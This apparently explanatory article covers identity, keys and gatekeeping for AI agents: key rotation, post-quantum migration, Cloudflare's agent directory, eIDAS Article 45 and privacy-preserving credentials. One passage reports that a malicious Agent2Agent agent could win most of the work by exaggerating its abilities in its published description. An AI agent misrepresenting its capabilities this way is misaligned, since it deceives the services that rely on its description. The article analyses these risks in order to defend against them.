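KERI entries don't depend on a particular ledger, so the company could move its history to new witnesses. Copies of Bluesky's directory also exist, and other operators could take over if it failed. But Microcosm warns that the new operators might disagree about when each change happened, and therefore about which changes were valid.

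### One operator identity, many agent keys

An agent that runs for 40 seconds has no need to rotate its key. The company behind it does. In the hierarchy that Surapani and colleagues propose, the operator supplies credentials to the agents below it and takes responsibility for running them. The travel company could arrange its keys in the same way:

| Key | What it signs | Where the company keeps it | How often it changes |
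|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery key | A replacement for the operator key | Offline, in two parts held by different people | Every few years, or after a theft |
| Operator key | Credentials for agents | In secure hardware on one server | Every few months |
| Agent key | Requests to the airline | In the memory of one running copy | Every few minutes |

The airline attaches the record and the credit to the operator's identity. A stolen agent key gives the thief a credential that soon expires. Someone who steals the operator key can create false agents, but the company can replace that key with the recovery key and keep its identity.

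The company could compute all its agents' keys from one secret to avoid storing thousands of them, but anyone who stole the secret could compute them too. In a discussion on a W3C mailing list, O'Hare suggested giving agents independent keys and having the parent sign a statement granting each one its authority. If someone steals the parent's key, the company has to replace those statements, but the agents' own identities survive. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) lacks this separation because it ties an agent's identity to a single blockchain key. It acknowledges that anyone who copies the key duplicates the identity, and that real recovery would need a mechanism for authorising a new key that a thief couldn't access with the leaked secret.

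Sharing one key among many copies of an agent makes rotation much harder. Suppose a thousand copies of the booking agent use the same key, and the company discovers that a thief has it but doesn't know which copy leaked it. The company has to send a new private key to all thousand, and if the thief is still inside one of them, the thief gets the new key as well. If 990 copies switch within a minute, the company can either withdraw the old key at once and interrupt whatever the other ten are doing, or leave it valid for another hour, during which the thief can keep using it.

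If each copy has its own key, the company can withdraw one key and the other 999 copies keep working. Bluesky's shared rotation keys carry the same danger as a key shared between copies, but on a larger scale, and Agent IO recommends a separate rotation key for each user.

### A new model under an old key

The company may also replace the model behind an agent while keeping the same key. The airline then has to decide how much to rely on the agent's old record.

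A valid identity is poor evidence of what an agent can do. Xu and colleagues cite the security company Trustwave's analysis of Agent2Agent, the protocol that the TU Berlin agents used. The analysis showed that a malicious agent could attract most of the work by exaggerating its abilities in its published description, without breaking any identity check.

The answer depends on what the record is about. The travel company owes its bills whichever model it runs, so its payment record should survive the change. Its agent's record of booking the right flights is weaker evidence, because the new model may make different mistakes. The airline could count the old bookings at a discount. If the old model made *n₀* bookings with *f₀* errors, the new one has made *n₁* with *f₁* errors, and *w* is the weight of an old booking, the estimated error rate is

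r = (w f₀ + f₁) / (w n₀ + n₁)

Suppose the old model made 5 errors in 1,000 bookings, and the new one has made 5 in its first 50.

| Weight of an old booking | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (the record carries over in full) | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% |
| 0 (the record starts again) | 10.0% |

If the old record keeps its full weight, it hides a serious problem. An operator could even build up a good record with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. But if the record restarts from zero, an agent might never earn much trust, because AI developers update their models often, and operators would have a reason to conceal changes. A low weight seems the best compromise, along with a temporary limit on purchases after each declared change. The airline could investigate how low the weight should be by comparing error rates before and after past changes.

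### Replacing every key for post-quantum signatures

All the methods so far assume that some keys stay safe when others fail. A large enough quantum computer would break that assumption, because it could work out the private key from any RSA or elliptic-curve public key. Nearly all of today's certificates, credentials and self-issued identities use one of these two kinds of key. Everyone would need new keys based on *post-quantum* mathematics, including the CAs and registries that serve as trust anchors.

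In early December 2026, governments urged organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), three US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies didn't identify the systems, and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency nevertheless told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up immediately. An executive order from June already required the most important government systems to switch to post-quantum digital signatures by 2031.

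A British official confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and said that Britain's 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems wasn't optional (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 3 December, NIST (2026) advised organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans.

Much of the urgency concerns encryption, because an attacker can store secret messages now and read them later. Login signatures don't have this problem, because someone who breaks the booking agent's key in 2035 can't use it to buy a ticket in 2026. Keys that last five minutes are also easy to replace. Trust anchors are harder to replace, since a root key may stay in the airline's software or hardware for a decade or more. Signed records also need protection, because someone who could forge old signatures could invent a booking order from years ago.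 A trusted timestamp made before the signature method was broken would distinguish a real order from a forged one, as long as the timestamp's own method was still secure.

The three kinds of credential face different amounts of work:

- **Certificates.** Post-quantum signatures are large. The smallest in ML-DSA, NIST's main standard for them, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. In Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), the Chrome team plans a separate list of quantum-resistant roots. A CA would sign the top hash of a Merkle tree covering up to millions of certificates, and each website would send only a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. Google plans to open the list to more CAs in the third quarter of 2027. For private CAs, including those that certify agents, it expects to support ordinary certificates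 with post-quantum signatures sooner.
- **Verifiable credentials.** The regulator needs a new key, the trust registry has to list it, and the regulator has to sign every current licence again.
- **Self-issued keys.** Under Web Bot Auth, the travel company can add a post-quantum key to the list on its website, once services support that type. Under did:plc, rotation keys can use only two elliptic curves, so the directory has to change its rules first. With did:key, every customer needs a new identifier.

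Web of Trust, an online catalogue of identity standards, calls KERI's key rotation post-quantum secure. A quantum computer could find private key A from public key A, but it couldn't find private key B, because the company has published only a hash of public key B and known quantum methods don't reverse a good hash. This protection ends when the company reveals public key B, so B should itself be a post-quantum key.

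The new methods may need replacing too. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the hurry because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. ML-DSA relies on mathematical problems involving structured lattices. Anthropic said its November research had lowered long-term confidence in these problems, but NIST assessed that research and remains confident in its standards. One precaution is to require two signatures, one from an old algorithm and one from a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. A root key, which signs rarely, could instead use NIST's hash-based standard, whose signatures are larger but don't depend on lattices. *Cryptographic agility* (2026), from Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, recommends designing systems so that their owners can change algorithms again.

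Distributing a new trust anchor takes time even when nobody has broken the old one. The managers of the domain name system's root key began publishing its replacement in January 2025 for a changeover planned for October 2026. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* explains that progress can be measured in part because the servers that check domain signatures can report which root keys they trust. Private CAs for agents have no comparable system, so before a CA stopped using its old root, it wouldn't know which airlines had installed the new one.

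Customers known only by a did:key have the least room for delay. Each one has to use its old key to sign a statement naming its new post-quantum identifier, and the airline has to record that statement while the old algorithm is still secure. Once the algorithm is no longer secure, anyone with a suitable computer could sign such a statement and claim the customer's record.

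## Who controls the list, and what it costs

A company that protects its keys and replaces them on time can still lose access to the airline if somebody removes it from a list. Supporters of self-issued identity object most strongly to this control over access. Whoever decides which issuers or agents to accept can exclude rivals, charge for entry and track who uses which services.

A list of issuers is usually less dangerous than a list of agents. If browser makers reject one certificate authority (CA), the travel company can buy a certificate from another, but it may have no alternative if a company that filters traffic for many websites rejects the booking agent.

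### Cloudflare's directory

Cloudflare filters traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites. Automated programs account for more than half of the traffic that reaches them, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). The company keeps a directory of bots and agents that it considers honest, and Cloudflare's *Verified bots* explains how to join:

1. The operator makes its agent identifiable, for example by signing requests with Web Bot Auth or publishing the internet addresses it uses.
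2. The operator submits a form through Cloudflare's website.
3. Cloudflare checks that the agent identifies itself honestly, keeps to a reasonable request rate and obeys robots.txt, the file in which a website tells automated visitors what they may open.
4. Cloudflare either adds the agent to its public directory or rejects it. The operator's dashboard doesn't show the reason for a rejection, so the operator has to ask customer support.

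Cloudflare can remove an agent whose traffic doesn't match its declared purpose, or whose operator has left a security flaw unpatched. The second ground gives Cloudflare a lot of discretion, because almost every company has an unpatched flaw somewhere.

The best-known removal came in August 2025, when Cloudflare took the AI search company Perplexity off its list, accusing it of disguising its crawler to get around websites' restrictions. Cloudflare had run the tests behind the accusation and also decided the penalty. Perplexity denied the accusation and said Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's.

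Agent Community accepts that signed requests are the right foundation but objects that Cloudflare vets the agents, sets the policy and sells the resulting analysis. In August 2025 it also complained that agents needed a minimum amount of traffic to join and lost their place when they became inactive. That rule might have been a problem for seasonal businesses, such as a company that sells only ski holidays, but it isn't among the two requirements Cloudflare now lists. Bright Data's *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many* accuses Cloudflare of trying to become a toll booth for public information. Bright Data sells data collected from websites, so it has an obvious interest in keeping them open. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* is more concerned about researchers and start-ups, which often can't pay for access as large AI companies can.

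Cloudflare's main answer is that nobody has to use its list. *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes a simple registry format, a text file listing the web addresses of agents' public keys. Anyone can publish one, and a website can import several. The airline could combine its trade body's list with its own and ignore Cloudflare's assessment of the booking agent.

Comparing lists would reduce Cloudflare's power considerably if websites did it, but small sites have little reason to when their security supplier provides a list. They also have less control over how they use Cloudflare's list. All Cloudflare customers can allow or block broad groups such as search crawlers and agents, but the rule field that picks out verified agents serving many users requires an Enterprise plan, according to Cloudflare's *cf.bot_management.signed_agent*.

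Services can also decide which agents to admit. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced controls for this on 4 November. A website can now allow each supported personal agent, block it, or block it only on pages with advertisements, according to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026). Flanagan points out that an agent which compares prices and buys without seeing an advertisement threatens some businesses. An airline might therefore block an honest agent because it keeps finding cheaper flights elsewhere. Reliable identification makes such blocking easier, even when the agent issued its own key.

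### Article 45

In Europe the argument was over who should control the list of issuers in web browsers. The European Union's approved providers can issue *qualified website authentication certificates* (QWACs), which name the legal organisation behind a website. Browser makers were free to ignore these certificates, but in June 2021 the European Commission proposed changing Article 45 of the eIDAS regulation to require browsers to recognise them and display the organisation's name.

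Mozilla objected that governments would choose whom browsers trusted. A careless or compliant issuer in one member state could then help someone intercept traffic across the EU. Biometric Update's *Mozilla steps up its attack on revising EU’s eIDAS regulations* reports Mozilla's warning that the change could make state surveillance easier. More than 500 researchers signed an open letter with similar concerns. Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) added that browsers' existing requirements were in some respects stricter than the proposal's.

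The surveillance worry has a precedent in Kazakhstan, which in 2019 told citizens to install a government root certificate and used it to intercept connections to popular websites. Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the certificate. The DigiNotar case also supports the browser makers' side, since they rejected the company's roots while the Dutch government was still defending the certificates it had bought.

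Supporters replied that browser makers were themselves an unelected authority. European Signature Dialog (2023), which speaks for European certificate providers, complained that there was "no recourse or oversight to browsers’ decisions". The criticism is fair, because Google decides which CAs Chrome accepts while running its own CA, and a small European issuer that Chrome rejects has no independent body to appeal to. The supporters' case for displaying company names was weaker, because users had hardly noticed the names that browsers showed for extended-validation certificates. Dikshit et al. (2025) reviewed the controversy in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* and found that some supporters had dismissed the critics' arguments as disinformation.

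The regulation the EU adopted in April 2024 gave each side part of what it wanted. Browser makers must recognise QWACs and display the names in them, but can still decide how to secure the connection. They may act against particular certificates if they have well-founded security concerns and notify the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the issuer's approval in place, it asks the browser maker to reverse its action.

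Under one European technical specification, a website uses an ordinary certificate for encryption and a separate qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC), tied to the first, for the organisation's name. A dishonest QWAC issuer could then certify a false name but couldn't help anyone read the traffic.

The Commission's detailed rules, which the identity company iGrant.io reproduces in *eIDAS*, apply from 6 January 2027, so nobody yet knows how often browser makers and supervisors will clash. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked in *eIDAS Implementing Act* (2025) that QWAC issuers not have to join the browser makers' root programs. It also wanted to put off public logging of QWACs until Europe had its own logs, a delay that would make false QWACs harder to spot.

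European payment firms already use QWACs to identify themselves to banks' programming interfaces, with no browser involved, and Bitkom also feared that the new rules would leave those certificates in doubt. This use is closer to the booking agent's situation, and an airline could identify travel companies in the same way. Browser makers no longer want to provide a list of issuers for client certificates, but the airline would get a publicly supervised one and could still refuse any issuer it distrusted.

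### Let's Encrypt

Joining an official list doesn't have to be expensive. Before Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, most website owners had to pay for a certificate and install it by hand. Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automated their installation, while following the same rules and passing the same audits as commercial certificate authorities.

By February 2020 Let's Encrypt had issued a billion certificates and was serving about 192 million websites. It had 13 full-time staff and a yearly budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per website. The share of web pages that browsers loaded over encrypted connections had risen from 58% to 81% in under three years. Free certificates contributed to that rise, but so did Chrome, which had started to label unencrypted sites "not secure".

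Browsers accepted early Let's Encrypt certificates only because IdenTrust, an established CA, had signed the intermediate certificates used to issue them. Let's Encrypt's own root wasn't on all the major lists of trusted roots until August 2018. A new issuer of agent credentials would probably need a similar sponsor, and an incumbent that saw it as a competitor might refuse.

Low barriers also let in criminals. In March 2017 the researcher Vincent Lynch estimated that Let's Encrypt had issued more than 14,000 certificates to phishing sites with "PayPal" in their names. Let's Encrypt held that a CA is badly placed to police what websites do. I think that was right for encryption, since even a dishonest site's visitors are better off if strangers can't read their traffic. The same policy would be a poor one for an issuer whose credential the airline relies on when it lets an agent buy on credit.

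### One credential, many services

Even a free list that admits everyone can reduce Alice's privacy. If her personal agent presents the same credential to an airline, a pharmacy and a recruitment site, the three can compare records and link her requests. Flanagan warns that these requests may show what she did and which decisions she is willing to delegate.

Self-issued identity can be worse for privacy. When the travel company's agent signs its requests, Alice is one of thousands of customers behind the same domain. If she runs her own agent and signs everything with a key on her own domain, the domain identifies her everywhere. She could create a free new key for each service, but then no service could learn from her good record at another.

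### Selective disclosure

*Selective disclosure* lets the holder of a credential show some of its claims and hide the rest. Suppose Alice's university gives her a credential containing her name, date of birth, course and student status, and the airline offers student fares. A common method works like this:

1. For each claim, the university's software chooses a random number, called a *salt*, and computes H(salt ‖ claim), where H is a hash function.
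2. The university signs the list of hashes and gives Alice the signed list, the claims and the salts.
3. Her agent sends the airline the signed list, together with the claim "student" and its salt.
4. The airline hashes that claim with its salt, finds the result in the list and checks the university's signature.

The salts stop the airline from guessing the hidden claims. Without them, it could find Alice's date of birth by hashing all 36,500 or so dates in the past century and checking which hash matched.

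The signed list is the same every time, so the airline and a bookshop can use it to recognise her without knowing her name. The university can avoid this by issuing fifty single-use copies, each with new salts and a new key. Each copy also needs its own position on any revocation list, since a shared position would link them again. The university could still match the copies if the services showed them to it. BBS, a newer signature scheme, prevents this too by letting the agent compute a fresh proof for each service from one credential.

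### A different identifier for each service

The airline may want to recognise Alice when she returns, which single-use credentials prevent. Her agent could instead have a secret *k* and compute a separate identifier for each service *s*:

ID(s) = H(k ‖ s)

The airline would see the same identifier on every visit, and the pharmacy would see a different one. Neither could compute the other's without *k*. But if Alice can choose a new *k* whenever she likes, she can cheat the airline and return under a new identifier. Preventing this again requires an issuer to make sure she has only one *k*, as the intermediary does in Friedman and Resnick's scheme.

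Neither method protects Alice's privacy much after a purchase. The airline needs her name for the ticket and the hotel needs it for the room, so they can match her records without any identifier from the agent. Both methods protect her most while the agent is still searching, when the airline also has the least reason to know who she is.

### Cloudflare's hashed user ID

Cloudflare first offered its *Hashed User ID* as a tool against account fraud. In November 2026 it proposed using the tool for shared agents as well. It works with the website's own accounts:

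1. Alice's agent logs in to her account with the airline, and the login request passes through Cloudflare.
2. Cloudflare turns the username into a fixed code that is unique to that account and that website.
3. The airline sees the account's activity listed under the code, including which agents have acted for it.
4. If the account is abusive, the airline blocks the code. Everyone else who uses the same agent can continue.

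| Who | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| The airline | The account's internet addresses, locations, devices, browsers and logins |
| Another website | A different code for Alice, which it can't match to the airline's |
| Cloudflare | The username as it passes through, and Alice's traffic at every website it protects |
| The company that runs the agent | Nothing new from the code, but it already handles her instructions |

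Lee says in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that Cloudflare doesn't log or store the username for this service. Alice has to trust Cloudflare on this. The code also doesn't hide her from the airline, which knows its customers' usernames and can match them by login time. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* describes the feature as opt-in, but the website's owner, not Alice, decides whether to opt in.

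It is a sensible tool for a limited problem, and it reveals little the airline couldn't already find in its records. But it doesn't work for visitors who haven't logged in, and a blocked customer can open another account. If the travel company books everything through one company account, the code identifies the company, not Alice.

Cloudflare is also experimenting with giving websites information about an agent's user, which could expose much more than the hashed ID, depending on what it includes. Rijo reports that Cloudflare has formed a coalition to take its ideas on agents and their users to standards bodies, but hasn't named the members. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whose interests the proposals will reflect.

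### Limiting an agent without identifying its user

sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises Cloudflare's view that a system for limiting requests can have only two of three properties: it can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable. Self-issued keys are decentralised and anonymous, but anyone can escape a limit by making another key. Cloudflare has proposed anonymous credentials, which give up decentralisation to keep the other two.

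In a typical design, an issuer checks Alice once and signs a secret *k* without seeing it. For her *i*-th request of the day to a service *s*, her agent sends a tag

T = F(k, s, day, i)

Here F is a function whose results look random to anyone without *k*. The agent also proves, without revealing *k* or *i*, that the issuer signed *k* and that *i* is between 1 and 100. The airline can't link the tags to each other or to Alice. But after 100 requests she has run out of valid numbers, and the airline will notice if her agent repeats a tag.

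This would stop one customer's agent from flooding the airline with searches. It wouldn't help the airline recover money from her, and somebody would still have to decide who gets a credential. Cloudflare itself warns in PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* that once such a system exists, "what gets proven can expand". Websites might first ask for proof that a visitor is within a limit and later demand an account with a large technology company.

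### Is the gatekeeping worth it?

Whether a list does more good than harm depends partly on how many honest agents it keeps out. Suppose 1,000 new agents approach the airline, and 50 of them would each commit a $200 fraud. A list that stops 40 of these saves $8,000. If each honest agent would bring the airline $100 in profit, the list is worth using only if it excludes fewer than 80 of the 950 honest ones. This calculation leaves out the harm to the excluded companies and to customers who have less choice as a result.

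Nobody has published the figures needed to do this for a real directory. Lee reports that Cloudflare's systems caught an average of 6.9 billion suspicious login attempts a day in one week, but that figure doesn't show how many were honest or how many would have succeeded.

Cloudflare could provide much better evidence by publishing how many operators apply, how long they wait, and how many it rejects and why. If it rejected small operators or its own competitors far more often than others with similar conduct, the critics would have a strong case. Websites could also randomly admit some signed agents that aren't in the directory. If listed and unlisted agents caused similar losses, that would suggest the directory mostly keeps out honest newcomers. Much higher losses from unlisted agents would justify the directory.

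The dispute over Article 45 can be judged by any cases after January 2027 in which a browser maker blocks a qualified issuer and a supervisor asks the browser maker to lift the block. An issuer later found to have been compromised would justify the browser makers' fears, while repeated blocks without a good security reason would show that European issuers were right to want someone to appeal to.
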